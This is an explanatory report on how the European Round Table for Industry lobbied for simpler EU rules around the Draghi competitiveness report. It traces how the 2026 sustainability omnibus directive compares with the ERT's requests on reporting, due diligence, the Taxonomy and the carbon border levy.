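# The European Round Table for Industry's campaign for competitiveness and simpler EU rules after the Draghi report

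## What the ERT is and what it wanted before the Draghi report

The European Round Table for Industry (ERT) is a forum of around 60 chief executives and chairs of large companies of European parentage. It has an office in Brussels and lobbies European Union (EU) institutions and national governments on economic policy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report requested by the president of the European Commission. The ERT has since campaigned for the EU to cut the time and money that companies spend following its rules, including those on sustainability, data and artificial intelligence. The campaign began before the report. The ERT was asking for fewer reporting duties in 2023, by which time the Commission had already promised them.

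### Members, money and access

Each ERT member is an individual who heads a company. The ERT (2026) listed 55 members in June 2026, including the leaders of Siemens, SAP, Airbus, TotalEnergies, Nokia and the chip-machine maker ASML. Some of the companies are from European countries outside the EU. Nestlé and Roche are Swiss, Norsk Hydro is Norwegian, and Jonathan Symonds, the ERT's chair since May 2026, also chairs the British drugmaker GSK. Members meet twice a year in a plenary session, where they make the decisions. Between sessions, according to the ERT's website, members chair working groups of company experts, who draft recommendations on subjects such as the single market, energy or "Tech, AI & Data".

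BusinessEurope, the other big business group in Brussels, is a federation of national associations, such as Italy's Confindustria, that answer to their own members. The ERT needs only a few dozen people to agree, all of whom run very large firms. Its positions are therefore those of multinationals, and may differ from what a supplier with forty employees wants.

According to the ERT's latest figures, its members' companies provide 6 million jobs worldwide, take in €3 trillion a year and spend €120 billion a year on research and development. These numbers are rough. In a leaflet from late May 2025, the ERT (2025) gave 5 million jobs, €2 trillion and €60 billion, much the same as in January 2024, but by mid-September 2025 it was using the higher figures. Established companies do not double their research spending in four months, so the older figures were probably out of date, or the ERT changed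 how it counts.

The two organisations also declare very different lobbying budgets. LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* (2024), a data card built on the EU's lobby register, puts BusinessEurope's costs for 2023 at €6.0–6.5 million and counts 451 high-level meetings with the Commission. The ERT declares €400,000–499,999 a year and has had more than 150 such meetings in ten years, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025). On those numbers, the ERT gets about a third as many meetings for less than a tenth of the money. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, considers the ERT's figure unrealistically low, and the register is voluntary and weakly policed. But part of the gap may be real, because a group whose members include the heads of Siemens and Airbus does not need many paid lobbyists to get a meeting.

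ERT delegations meet some of the EU's most senior leaders. One met Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, on the evening of 15 September 2025, and the ERT (2025) used the occasion to urge cuts "going beyond the 25% reduction in the reporting requirements". Another visited Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni in Rome in July 2024, which the ERT (2024) described as part of a "longstanding pattern" of meetings with heads of government across the EU. The Italian government's *Meeting with delegation from European Round Table for Industry (ERT)* (2024) confirms the visit and lists simpler administrative procedures among the topics.

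The Commission itself helped create this kind of access. *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, by Salén and Ballor, recounts that the Commission organised groups of business leaders to advise it in the 1970s and 1980s, and that one of them, the "Big 12 Roundtable", laid the foundation for the ERT. Seventeen business leaders launched the ERT in April 1983. In January 1985 one of its members, Wisse Dekker of Philips, published a plan for a single European market by 1990. The Commission under Jacques Delors published its own white paper that June, with some 300 legislative proposals, which led to the 1992 deadline.

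### How the EU changes its rules

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, can amend a proposal and must agree on one text before it becomes law. The same process applies to amending or repealing an existing law, and an "omnibus" is a package that amends several laws at once. A company that wants a rule removed therefore needs the Commission to propose the change and a majority in both Parliament and the Council to approve it, so it has good reason to meet prime ministers as well as commissioners. A law can also let the Commission settle technical details through "delegated acts", which Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite.

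Most of the laws in dispute are either regulations or directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own national law, so a company operating across the EU can face 27 versions. The ERT repeatedly complains about this model, "one Directive + 27 different Member State laws", in its *Single Market Obstacles Technical Study* (2024).

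The EU calls making all this easier "simplification", which is different from deregulation. If a company must send the same emissions data to two authorities in two formats, merging the two reports is simplification, because the company saves work and both authorities still get all the information they got before. Abolishing a company's legal duty to check its suppliers for forced labour would also save it money, possibly a lot more, but this would be deregulation because the company would no longer have to check.

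Politicians who favour lighter rules usually say they want only simplification. When Draghi's report came out, Andreas Schwab, a member of the European Parliament from the centre-right EPP group, said in an EPP Group statement that the EU should reduce the burden on companies, "not the rules they must respect". He also welcomed a significant cut in reporting obligations for smaller firms. The distinction between burden and rules is hard to maintain for reporting, because exempting a company from publishing a report reduces its paperwork but also deprives investors and the public of the information the report would have contained. A total of euros saved does not separate cuts in paperwork from cuts in the rules themselves.

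### The 25% target

The EU states its own goal as such a tally. According to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules*, the EU aims by 2030 to cut administrative costs and reporting obligations by at least 25% for all businesses, worth €37.5 billion, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. If €37.5 billion is a quarter of the total, the total is about €150 billion.

Von der Leyen made the 25% pledge in March 2023, a year and a half before the Draghi report. On 16 March the Commission published a broader plan, *Long-term competitiveness of the EU* (European Commission, 2023), and BusinessEurope (2023) welcomed her "recent pledge to reduce reporting burden by 25%" the same day. The 35% figure for smaller firms appears to have come later.

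The 25% target also predates the ERT's main policy paper of the period, *Securing Europe's place in a new world order*, published in October 2023. In its foreword, Jean-François van Boxmeer, chair of Vodafone and, at the time, of the ERT, wrote that members were "impatient" to see the Commission meet the target. The number therefore can't have come from that paper or from Draghi's. Earlier ERT lobbying may have helped, since its members had been complaining about fragmented rules since at least 2021, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. Governments were also pushing to limit regulation by then. In May 2023 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a "regulatory break" in green legislation, and that August France and Germany asked the Commission to reduce companies' reporting obligations.

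### What the ERT asked for in 2023 and early 2024

The October 2023 paper was a programme for the EU's 2024–2029 term. The ERT wanted a stronger "competitiveness check" on all EU rules, fewer reporting requirements and lower compliance costs. It dismissed the Commission's "one in, one out" rule, under which each new burden is supposed to replace an old one, as a token measure that lacked practical application. It wanted the EU to check its rules systematically for contradictions, use delegated acts only in exceptional circumstances, and rely less on targets and reporting duties and more on incentives to invest. It also warned that "unnecessary, burdensome obligations" on digital technology would hold back European industry.

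In much of the paper, however, the ERT called for more action at EU level. It wanted a common energy market with harmonised permits and taxes, harmonised rules on radio spectrum, and a Commission that forces member states to remove unlawful barriers. These measures would reduce the number of different rules a company faces by moving power to Brussels, rather than by simply cutting rules.

To show that Europe was in decline, the ERT pointed out that the EU's share of world industrial output fell from almost 25% in 2000 to 16.3% in 2020. The fall is real, but it is poor evidence against EU regulation, because the United States' share fell nearly as much under a regulatory system that the ERT describes as more agile. The US share was level with the EU's in 2000, and on the ERT's own chart it was down to 16% by 2021. China gained most of the share that both lost.

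The ERT also used its members' opinions as evidence. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, surveys them twice a year. Between 26 September and 11 October 2023, 54 of the 56 members it asked responded. Panitsas (2023), in *Complex and Incoherent Regulation Puts Pressure on Europe’s Competitiveness*, reported that a majority ranked complex or incoherent regulation as the top risk to Europe's competitiveness. Only 15% were optimistic that policymakers would take ambitious action on it within three years.

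The detailed answers are less clear-cut. Members rated how important each factor would be:

| Factor | Very important | Important | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex or incoherent regulation | 56% | 30% | 86% |
| High energy prices | 49% | 41% | 90% |
| Geopolitical tensions | 48% | 42% | 90% |
| Industrial policy in other countries | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 15% | 63% | 78% |

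Regulation comes first only if one counts the "very important" answers alone, and with so few respondents its lead over energy prices is about four people. It drops to third when the "important" answers are included. A majority rating it very important also doesn't mean that a majority ranked it first. Six months later, *CEO Confidence Improves Globally, But Little Pain-Relief Is Expected for Europe* (Panitsas, 2024) made the larger claim that "more than 80%" had ranked regulation the number one obstacle, which looks like the 86% from the last column, described differently. In that spring's survey, 91% called better and simpler regulation a high-impact way to restore competitiveness. The response rates are excellent, and there is little doubt that ERT members dislike the rules they work under, but a survey of this kind does not measure what those rules cost them.

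On 13 February 2024 the Single Market Coalition (2024), a group of 25 business associations, issued a joint statement that Europe had reached "another Delors moment". The statement had the ERT's *Single Market Compendium of obstacles* (2024) attached, a list of more than 100 barriers and burdens that ERT staff had compiled from descriptions by companies and associations. That spring and summer the list went into the Commission's database of single market obstacles. The ERT had also published 30 such stories from its members in 2021 but, by its own account, never got a formal response.

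The technical study of the same month builds on that list. The ERT proposed a 2030 deadline for completing the single market in selected areas, possibly a new Commission department for market integration, and a spreadsheet in which the Commission would track every barrier companies report until they get an adequate answer. It rejected a general "regulatory break" as too blunt, because fields such as batteries and net-zero technologies would gain from more harmonisation and new standards. It also quoted a Commission finding that 60% of the barriers businesses report are of the same type as 20 years earlier, and that many of them stem from national rules and practices. Cutting EU reporting duties would not remove those barriers. The study's largest figure, an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that removing barriers could add €2.8 trillion to GDP by 2032, is for deeper integration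 and cannot be used as the value of reducing paperwork.

The ERT was more critical about paperwork, saying that reporting requirements had risen since the spring of 2023 despite von der Leyen's pledge to cut them. It named new rules on foreign subsidies, cybersecurity and sustainability reporting, but gave no total. It also held her to a 25% cut by the autumn of 2023, which seems too harsh. According to *New strategies to enhance EU competitiveness*, a summary by Regelrådet, Sweden's Better Regulation Council, the Commission had planned to put forward its first proposals by then.

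The European Commission took a different view, writing in *The 2024 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report* (2024) that burdens had "started to decrease". It cited a survey in which businesses scored the ease of complying with regulation at 3.80 out of 7 in 2022, up from 3.64 in 2021, and a calculation that its 2022 proposals would save €7.3 billion more in administrative costs than they added. Both sides could have been right, because both figures predate the period the ERT was complaining about and the savings were calculated from proposals rather than adopted laws.

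### The meeting with Draghi

By then the ERT had put its case to Draghi in person. On 10 January 2024, eight months before his report appeared, he met a delegation at the Bank of Italy's building in Milan. The ERT (2024) named five members: van Boxmeer, Ilham Kadri of the chemicals company Syensqo, Dimitri Papalexopoulos of TITAN Cement, Jim Hagemann Snabe of Siemens and Jacob Wallenberg of Investor AB. The agenda included a more coherent regulatory environment, better conditions for investment, a deeper single market and innovation. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Draghi sees European industry managers*, the talks lasted about three hours and Vittorio Colao, a former Italian minister, also took part.

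The meeting was private, and the public accounts cover only the agenda and what people told reporters at the door. Draghi called it "one of the many meetings" he was holding and said he would listen, according to Pollina and Vagnoni's Reuters article *Former ECB chief preparing report on EU competitiveness*. Van Boxmeer said afterwards that the ERT's views would be "input for his plan". Asked about priorities, he put the energy transition first, and neither outlet quoted him mentioning reporting duties.

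Other groups also contacted Draghi. BusinessEurope's *EU industry has high expectations of the upcoming EU competitiveness report* (2024) records that a BusinessEurope delegation met him the next day. In May 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory sent an open letter to Draghi and von der Leyen, and followed it with an article arguing that Draghi's work lacked transparency and risked "capture by big business".

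## From the Draghi report to the Commission's programme

Draghi's report came out on 9 September 2024. It is about 400 pages long, and regulation is only one of its subjects. Draghi calls for action in three areas: closing the EU's innovation gap with the United States and China, combining decarbonisation with competitiveness, and depending less on other countries for raw materials, technology and defence.

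### What Draghi wrote about regulation

Draghi's complaint about regulation is mostly about young companies. He argues that most of Europe's productivity gap with the US comes from the tech sector. Europeans have plenty of ideas, but a company that tries to grow across the EU runs into restrictive rules that differ from state to state, and often cannot raise enough capital. Between 2008 and 2021, close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe that came to be worth over $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad. Most ERT members, by contrast, run established companies, and Draghi treats the long dominance of such firms as part of the problem. Carmakers have led Europe's research spending for 20 years, while in the US tech companies have overtaken them.

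Two of Draghi's figures on the regulatory burden soon appeared elsewhere. One is that more than half of small and medium-sized companies call regulatory obstacles and administrative burden their greatest challenge; BusinessEurope's *Reducing regulatory burden to restore the EU's competitive edge* gives the share as 55%. Like the ERT's surveys, this figure measures opinion rather than cost. The other, which Moller-Nielsen (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv, is that the EU passed roughly 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, against 3,500 pieces of legislation and 2,000 resolutions at federal level in the US. This comparison is weak evidence because it counts a minor technical act the same as a law that changes a whole industry, and the American total leaves out everything the 50 states passed.

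ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, highlights three of Draghi's remedies: a Commission vice-president for simplification, a new method for calculating the cost of new laws, and relief for small companies. Germany's industry federation, in *BTW 2025*, puts that relief at 50% for small and mid-sized firms. Draghi also wanted each new Commission to "stress-test" all existing regulation at the start of its term. According to CSIS's *The Draghi Report*, he wanted a "regulatory pause" in the next term as well.

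ECIPE, which supports these ideas, calls them "Draghi's recipe for deregulation". But Draghi told the European Parliament on 17 September 2024, while discussing hurdles for start-ups, "This is not about deregulation" (Draghi, 2024, *Address by Mr. Draghi*). He wanted "the right balance between caution and innovation" and rules that apply the same way across the EU.

### The €800 billion

The Draghi report cites Commission staff calculations that the EU needs an additional €750–800 billion of investment a year to meet its existing goals on climate, defence, research and digital networks. HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness* puts this at 4–5% of the EU's GDP. Draghi compares this with the Marshall Plan, which he says supplied 1–2% a year.

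Private investors have historically financed about 80% of investment in Europe. Simulations by Commission and International Monetary Fund staff suggested that private investors could not finance an increase of this size without public support, even if capital markets were better connected. Draghi therefore proposed common EU debt for some projects, such as breakthrough research, electricity grids and defence procurement.

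If the EU met its 25% target, the €37.5 billion saved would equal about 5% of one year's investment need, so in money terms less paperwork is a small part of Draghi's programme. This comparison slightly understates the value of simplification, because Draghi expects reform to raise productivity, and faster productivity growth could cut by a third the amount governments have to pay.

### How the ERT and the unions responded

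Van Boxmeer, the ERT's chair, called Draghi's vision "potentially transformative". In the remarks that Moller-Nielsen quotes, he praised the idea of "an EU rooted in better regulation" that makes better use of the tools it has. He did not mention the €800 billion or common debt in those remarks, but Moller-Nielsen's article is about regulation and may have left that out.

The ERT's later statements follow a similar pattern. Its members discussed the report with Draghi again in Rome in May 2025, and ERT's *Europe’s corporate leaders gear up to meet Europe’s Competitiveness challenge* (2025) lists financing among the "trickier aspects". In February 2025 the ERT asked for financial support for energy-intensive industries, and in September it welcomed the research funding planned for the next EU budget. But the eight requests it took to von der Leyen that September did not include common borrowing,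 so it left open where the money should come from.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents more than 45 million workers, reacted in nearly the opposite way. It supported the investment but wanted more of it to be public, with conditions on job quality. Its general secretary, Esther Lynch, said that "the focus on deregulation included in the report must be rejected".

Lynch objected particularly to Draghi's criticism of "gold-plating", in which a member state adds its own requirements to those in an EU directive. As the ETUC points out, directives set minimum standards, and a country may lawfully protect its workers better than the minimum. Some of the differences behind the ERT's complaint about 27 versions of one law are accidents of drafting that help nobody, but others are protections that a national parliament chose. Harmonising those protections would lower standards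 somewhere unless the EU adopted the highest level everywhere. The ETUC opposed any reduction of burdens that does not safeguard workers' rights. A smaller union confederation, CESI, welcomed the report's ambition, but its secretary general said in *Statement by CESI SG Klaus Heeger on the Draghi report* that the report overlooked workers' rights and public services.

### What ERT members said they would do

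The Conference Board surveyed the ERT's members again between 8 and 23 October 2024, and 55 of 60 replied. In *Confidence Drops, CEOs Urge Europe To Follow Mario Draghi’s Recommendations*, Panitsas (2024) reported that 86% were confident that fully implementing the Draghi report during the new Commission's term would improve conditions in their industries. About 80% agreed that it would motivate their companies to invest or operate in Europe rather than elsewhere. Only one member clearly disagreed, and most of the rest took no view.

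Members also chose the four things that would most motivate them to invest more in Europe. A "simpler and more innovation-friendly" regulatory environment came first, with 85%, ahead of economies of scale in a less fragmented single market (63%). Pan-European investment and demand for decarbonisation technology got about 48% each. The top answer is broad enough to cover both simplification and deregulation.

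Agreeing that something would motivate a company to invest is weaker than saying that the company will invest, and the ERT's press releases blurred the difference. In ERT's *Europe's business leaders would 'choose Europe', if Draghi Report is fully implemented* (2024), the 80% "would invest in the EU rather than elsewhere within 3 years". In January 2025, in ERT's *A compass to move Europe forward* (2025), their companies "would reinvest in the EU within 3 years". In May, "over 80%" would prioritise investing in the EU, and in September 80% would "reinvest in the EU as a priority". Panitsas's written account has no three-year limit, though the limit may come from the wording of the question.

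The ERT did keep the condition that the EU carry out the whole report. But its members had not committed to any sum, and in the same survey, as many expected to cut investment in Europe over the next six months as to raise it (20% each).

A year later the members were unimpressed. Fiorito (2025), in *CEO Confidence Still Wavering, Investments Stalled, EU Reforms in the Spotlight*, analysed answers that 51 of 54 members gave in the second half of October 2025. On the EU's simplification efforts, 69% saw no impact on the business case for investing in Europe and 20% saw a positive one. Members had also revised their investment plans during the year:

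| Investment plans for the next three years | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Will invest more | 8% | 45% |
| No change | 55% | 43% |
| Will invest less | 24% | 8% |
| Important decisions on hold | 14% | 4% |

"Europe is wasting a good crisis", the ERT (2025) concluded.

This does not contradict the 2024 answer, in which members said what they would do if the EU implemented the whole report. By November 2025 the EU had fully implemented only around 10% of the proposals, according to ÖGfE's *More Competitiveness and a New Industrial Strategy for Europe* (2025), an Austrian policy brief. A later count by the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, puts the share at 30%. Much of the simplification agenda had not been adopted either, which is why 90% of the members put adopting it among their top five requests for the next six months. Fiorito also names trade policy, especially American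 trade policy, as a crucial reason for the changed investment plans, so the 45% cannot be attributed to EU rules alone.

For the same reason, the 2024 answer cannot justify any single measure. The 80% were responding to a package that includes cheaper energy, common debt and some €800 billion a year of extra investment, and did not say that simplification alone would bring their own investment back. Since the EU is unlikely ever to implement the entire report, their statement may never be properly tested.

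The ERT (2026) reported that confidence slipped again in the first half of 2026 and had been below neutral for two years. Energy insecurity topped the list of geopolitical risks, and 65% doubted that the EU would complete the single market by 2030. Members were a little less gloomy about their own business in Europe, where sales prospects had improved. The overall fall came during an energy shock, so it is weak evidence about whether simplification is working.

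### Simplification becomes the programme

Von der Leyen set out the political guidelines for her second term in July 2024, two months before the Draghi report appeared. According to HSF Kramer, she said at the report's launch that Draghi's work had already informed the guidelines.

In September she sent each future commissioner a mission letter for the term. According to BusinessEurope (2025), she told them to help meet the targets for cutting reporting and to "stress test" the whole body of EU law. Draghi had recommended the stress test, but he wanted a 50% target for smaller firms rather than 35%.

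In the Budapest Declaration of 8 November 2024, national leaders called for a "simplification revolution" and asked the Commission to propose, in the first half of 2025, how to reach the 25% target. Three weeks later the ERT's vice-chair, Ilham Kadri, cited the declaration and the new survey results as reasons for governments to implement Draghi's report in full.

The Commission then published the Competitiveness Compass, its economic programme for the five-year term, on 29 January 2025. According to the Commission's *High-level conference on competitiveness*, 90% of the Compass's flagship initiatives are "directly inspired by Draghi". This share counts what the Commission announced, so it is compatible with the 10% that the EU had fully implemented by autumn 2025.

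The same day, the ERT welcomed the Compass as "ambitious" and said it made the Commission's promise of simplification concrete. It also praised the plans to reform competition policy and urged the Commission to "work closely with – and listen to – stakeholders like ERT" on the proposals to come. On 26 February the ERT (2025) said it had already given the Commission input "in recent months" on the Clean Industrial Deal, a plan for cleaner manufacturing, and on the first simplification omnibus, both of which followed the Compass. It did not claim to have helped write the Compass.

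The ERT's demands grew as the Commission acted. In February 2024 it had rejected a general "regulatory break" as too blunt. A year later it wanted "a moratorium on administrative burden". This was narrower than a regulatory break because it would allow new standards and harmonised rules, but it would go much further on paperwork than a 25% cut.

At the meeting with von der Leyen on 15 September 2025, simplification was second on the ERT's list of requests, after the single market. The ERT (2025) welcomed the omnibuses and looked forward to one on digital rules. It also called for going beyond 25% but gave no new figure. Its other requests were on competition policy, trade, innovation, digital technology, defence and energy. The next day, von der Leyen and Draghi opened a conference on how far the Commission had got with his recommendations.

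### How much of this was the ERT's doing?

The Irish Times (2026) observed that lobbyists and politicians who want to roll back EU rules constantly invoke Draghi. The ERT said in May 2025 that his report had "heavily informed" the Commission's agenda. If the ERT shaped the report, it also indirectly shaped that agenda.

The ERT could have had some influence on Draghi, since it put its case to him months before he finished his report. But von der Leyen had announced his assignment in September 2023, and the 25% target was even older.

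Other groups besides the ERT had access to Draghi. BusinessEurope met him, and so did the ETUC, which saw him in March 2024 and also gave him its own analyses. Draghi told Parliament that his talks with its political groups had "contributed decisively" to his thinking as he finished the report. He may have said this partly out of politeness, but he is not on record as giving the ERT as much credit.

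Draghi's competitiveness test resembles the ERT's "competitiveness check", and his stress test resembles its proposed search for contradictory rules. These similarities are weak evidence that the ERT influenced him, because the Commission already had a competitiveness check, which the ERT wanted strengthened, and many of Draghi's proposals had long been part of the EU debate (Centre for European Reform, 2024). An idea that only the ERT had proposed would be better evidence. Draghi's special relief for smaller firms does not directly benefit the ERT's members and is closer to what small-business groups were asking for.

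Others had made the same case. In April 2024 Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, published a report on the single market in which he blamed "over-regulation" for favouring non-European companies. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025), the text of the Compass, cites Letta and Draghi together with the Budapest Declaration and the Antwerp Declaration, a February 2024 call for an industrial deal. The chemical industry's association, Cefic (2024), counted almost 1,300 industry leaders among the Antwerp signatories and announced that Draghi had "heard our call". The ERT was represented in Antwerp, and by February 2025 Kadri, its vice-chair, was also Cefic's president. This overlap makes it hard to separate one group's influence from another's.

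Governments had their own reason to start with simplification. They disagree about common debt, which northern member states are especially wary of, whereas cutting reporting duties needs no new money. Von der Leyen's centre-right allies were also pressing her to review EU laws. Simplification might therefore have moved faster than the investment plan even without the ERT's campaign. Greens/EFA, the Green group in Parliament, objected to this selective reading of the reports and insisted that they meant more than "simplification".

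The Commission also seems to have influenced the ERT. In May 2025 the ERT reorganised its committees "to align with the priorities of the EU institutions", and one of the new committees covers single market completion and simplification. Most plausibly, the ERT added pressure in a direction the Commission had already chosen. Any larger effect would be easier to detect in a particular law, where a lobby group's request for a specific threshold or deadline can be compared with the final text.

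## The omnibus on sustainability reporting and supply chains

In January 2025, a month before the Commission published its first omnibus proposal, the ERT issued a 15-page paper listing the changes it wanted to the EU's sustainability rules. The resulting law, *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), took effect in March 2026. It includes much of what the ERT wanted but does not limit supply-chain checks to direct suppliers, which was one of the ERT's main requests. It also exempts most of the companies that the old rules would have covered, which the ERT had not asked for in its paper.

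### The four sets of rules

The ERT's paper and the Commission's proposals both dealt with these rules:

- The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to publish environmental, social and governance information, following detailed EU standards.
- The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CS3D) requires large companies to find and address human rights and environmental harm in their own operations and supply chains, and originally also required them to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan.
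- The EU Taxonomy classifies the economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable, and companies must report how much of their turnover and spending qualifies.
- The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) puts a carbon price on imports such as steel and aluminium, so importers have to find out how much their suppliers emitted.

In early 2025 no company had to comply with the CS3D yet. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), about 6,000 EU companies and 900 foreign ones would have had to comply, the largest from July 2027 and the rest by July 2029. CSRD reporting had only just begun. Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees had to publish their first reports, covering 2024, in 2025.

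### The ERT's evidence on costs

The ERT's *Reducing the reporting burden in the EU* (2025) accepts the purpose of these laws and says the organisation is "deeply convinced of the value of disclosing information on sustainability performance". But the ERT complains that the rules are long, vague and inconsistent. The Taxonomy rules alone run to nearly 700 pages, plus 175 pages of official answers to questions. Several EU laws also use different methods for calculating a carbon footprint, so a company may have to calculate the same emissions more than once and pay for more than one audit.

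Some of the other overlaps are less clear. The ERT asked the EU to drop the gender pay gap reports required by a separate law, because the CSRD already covers the subject. But the ERT itself explains in a footnote that the CSRD figure is a group-wide global average, while the other law requires figures for each company in the group. A group can have a small average gap and a large one in a particular subsidiary, so dropping the company-level reports would lose information.

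The paper reports that some companies hired between 15 and more than 100 full-time staff for their 2024 CSRD reporting, and that auditing and IT costs rose by "an additional double-digit figure" in millions of euros per company, which could mean anything from €10 million to €99 million. The ERT does not name the companies, say how many it asked or explain how they calculated the costs. It also does not separate setup costs from running costs, and the first year of a new reporting duty is usually the most expensive.

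The figures are still plausible for groups that operate in a hundred countries, but they are small relative to the companies' revenue. The ERT says its members' companies take in €3 trillion a year, or about €55 billion each. An extra €10–99 million is between 0.02% and 0.2% of that. It would be a larger share of profits, and some of it may well be wasted, but a cost of this size cannot explain much of Europe's competitiveness problem.

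The ERT called for a moratorium on administrative burden on 26 February 2025, the day the Commission published its proposal, but did not define the term. The January paper gives some idea of what it had in mind: an end to work on new reporting standards, a pause in writing the CS3D into national law, and no progress on pending tax directives until companies have less tax reporting to do.

### From request to law

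The Council agreed its position on the omnibus in June 2025, and Parliament agreed its own in November. Parliament's position came from a new coalition of conservative and right-wing parties, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 24 February 2026. Meanwhile, the EU had passed a shorter law postponing the deadlines so that companies would not have to prepare for duties it was about to change.

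| | ERT, January 2025 | Commission, February 2025 | Final directive, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting standards for particular sectors | Halt all work | Drop them | Dropped |
| Due diligence beyond direct suppliers | Only in limited cases | Only if there is plausible information about harm | Wherever harm is most likely and most severe |
| EU rules on civil liability (Article 29) | Remove | Remove, but keep the right to full compensation | As proposed |
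| Climate transition plans (Article 22) | Remove | Removal not among the main changes announced | Removed |
| Companies that the CSRD covers | No new size threshold requested | Over 1,000 employees, and over €50 million turnover or €25 million in assets | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover |
| EU companies that the CS3D covers | No new size threshold requested | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover, as before | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |

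The removal of Article 22 was deregulation. The ERT argued that the article duplicated the climate plans in EU laws on carbon trading and industrial emissions. But those plans are for individual plants, while Article 22 required a company to adopt and carry out a plan for its whole business. The EU had also dealt with part of the overlap already. As the ERT notes, a company that reported its plan under the CSRD did not need a second one for the CS3D. A company must still disclose its plan if it has one, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, but the CS3D no longer requires one.

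The omnibus also weakened civil liability but did not remove it. The original Article 29 set common conditions under which victims could claim damages from a company that had failed to carry out due diligence. The ERT feared "meritless, excessive, and expensive litigation" over suppliers that a company does not control. Victims now depend on each country's liability law, though they still have a right to full compensation if a court finds the company liable.

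Member states also no longer have to let trade unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf, or to apply their liability rules when foreign law governs the claim. Someone injured at a supplier's factory in Asia may therefore find it harder to sue in Europe. The ERT usually complains about 27 versions of one law, but here it asked the EU to give up common conditions and rely on national ones.

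Dropping the sector standards was also deregulation, although companies did not yet have to report under them. The ERT said that the first drafts, for oil, gas and mining, would double the reporting burden, but it did not say who had made the estimate. It wanted the EU to base any future standards on those of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which many companies already use. Making such standards compulsory would have been simplification, since investors would still have received comparable data for each industry, but the directive provides only for optional guidance.

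### Why the limit to direct suppliers failed

The Commission had largely accepted the ERT's request on due diligence. It proposed that companies fully check only their direct business partners, unless they had plausible information about harm further down the chain, as ESG Today's *EU to Exempt 80% of Companies from CSRD Sustainability Reporting Requirements* reported. Under the method Parliament and the Council chose instead, a company must first use reasonably available information to identify where in its operations and supply chains serious harm is most likely, then investigate those areas in depth. It may put direct partners first only when the risks are equally likely or equally severe.

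Suppose a food company buys cocoa from a trader in Europe, and the main risk is child labour on farms several steps up the supply chain. The ERT's version would usually have let the company check no further than the trader. The final law directs its attention to the farms and lets it spend less time on low-risk suppliers, even direct ones. This may also be cheaper than checking every direct supplier regardless of risk.

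NOVA BHRE's *Omnibus I*, written by practitioners who help companies with due diligence, argued that the Commission's proposal would increase burdens on business and weaken alignment with United Nations and OECD standards. The ERT itself cited those standards when it argued against detailed guidance, because they let a company fit its checks to its own risks. Generally limiting checks to direct suppliers would have made this harder.

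The final due diligence rules cut paperwork. Companies may ask business partners for information only when they need it, and may ask partners with fewer than 5,000 employees only when they cannot reasonably get it another way. This is mostly simplification, because the duty to look for serious harm remains. Other changes weaken the duty. For example, companies must now review their due diligence at least every five years instead of every year, or sooner if there are signs of new risks.

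The ERT also got only part of what it wanted on confidential information. It wanted all data points on planned investment and the expected financial effects of sustainability risks deleted, arguing that non-EU competitors do not have to publish such information. The directive lets companies leave out trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, information that would seriously damage their commercial position. But its preamble rejects the ERT's argument, stating that a company does not suffer such damage merely because foreign companies are exempt.

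### The Taxonomy and the carbon border levy

The ERT complained, understandably, that the Taxonomy set no minimum amount, so a company had to report even a single euro spent on a listed activity. It proposed a threshold, "for instance 10%" of the total, or leaving the decision to the company and its auditor. For a company with €100 billion in revenue, the ERT's own example, 10% is €10 billion, which could include businesses that investors want to know about. A much lower threshold would still have spared companies from reporting one-euro items.

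The European Commission proposed a threshold of this kind and a cut of about 70% in the reporting templates (*Commission simplifies rules on sustainability and EU investments*, 2025). It planned to use a delegated act for the detailed Taxonomy rules. Parliament and the Council did not accept a separate plan to change Taxonomy reporting through the omnibus directive, and left the Taxonomy Regulation unchanged.

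The ERT also wanted to remove human rights from the Taxonomy's minimum safeguards, arguing that the CS3D would cover them. In the same paper, it asked governments to stop writing the CS3D into national law until the EU had assessed its effect on competitiveness. If both had happened, neither law would have covered human rights in the meantime.

The ERT and the Commission both wanted to replace the carbon border levy's threshold of €150 in value with one based on weight. The ERT wanted to exclude imports of less than one tonne per supplier or installation in each reporting period, while the Commission proposed to exempt any importer that brings in no more than 50 tonnes a year in total. A manufacturer that buys 0.9 tonnes of steel parts from each of 60 suppliers would report nothing under the ERT's rule, but would have to report all 54 tonnes under the Commission's because the total exceeds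 the limit.

The Commission's version mainly helps small importers. The Commission estimated that it would exempt about 182,000 of them, or 90%, while the levy would still cover more than 99% of the emissions. Of all the changes in the package, this one has the best claim to be simplification, because it frees companies from a duty with almost no loss of the levy's environmental effect.

### Who wanted the higher thresholds

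The biggest cut, exempting companies by size, goes beyond anything in the ERT's paper. The Commission expected its proposal to remove about 80% of companies from the CSRD, and the final turnover threshold is nine times higher than the one it proposed. This is deregulation for the exempted companies, which no longer have to report. Most ERT members run companies far too large to benefit directly. The directive's preamble justifies the new thresholds by quoting Draghi, who had called for the EU to "better consider the size of companies affected by regulation".

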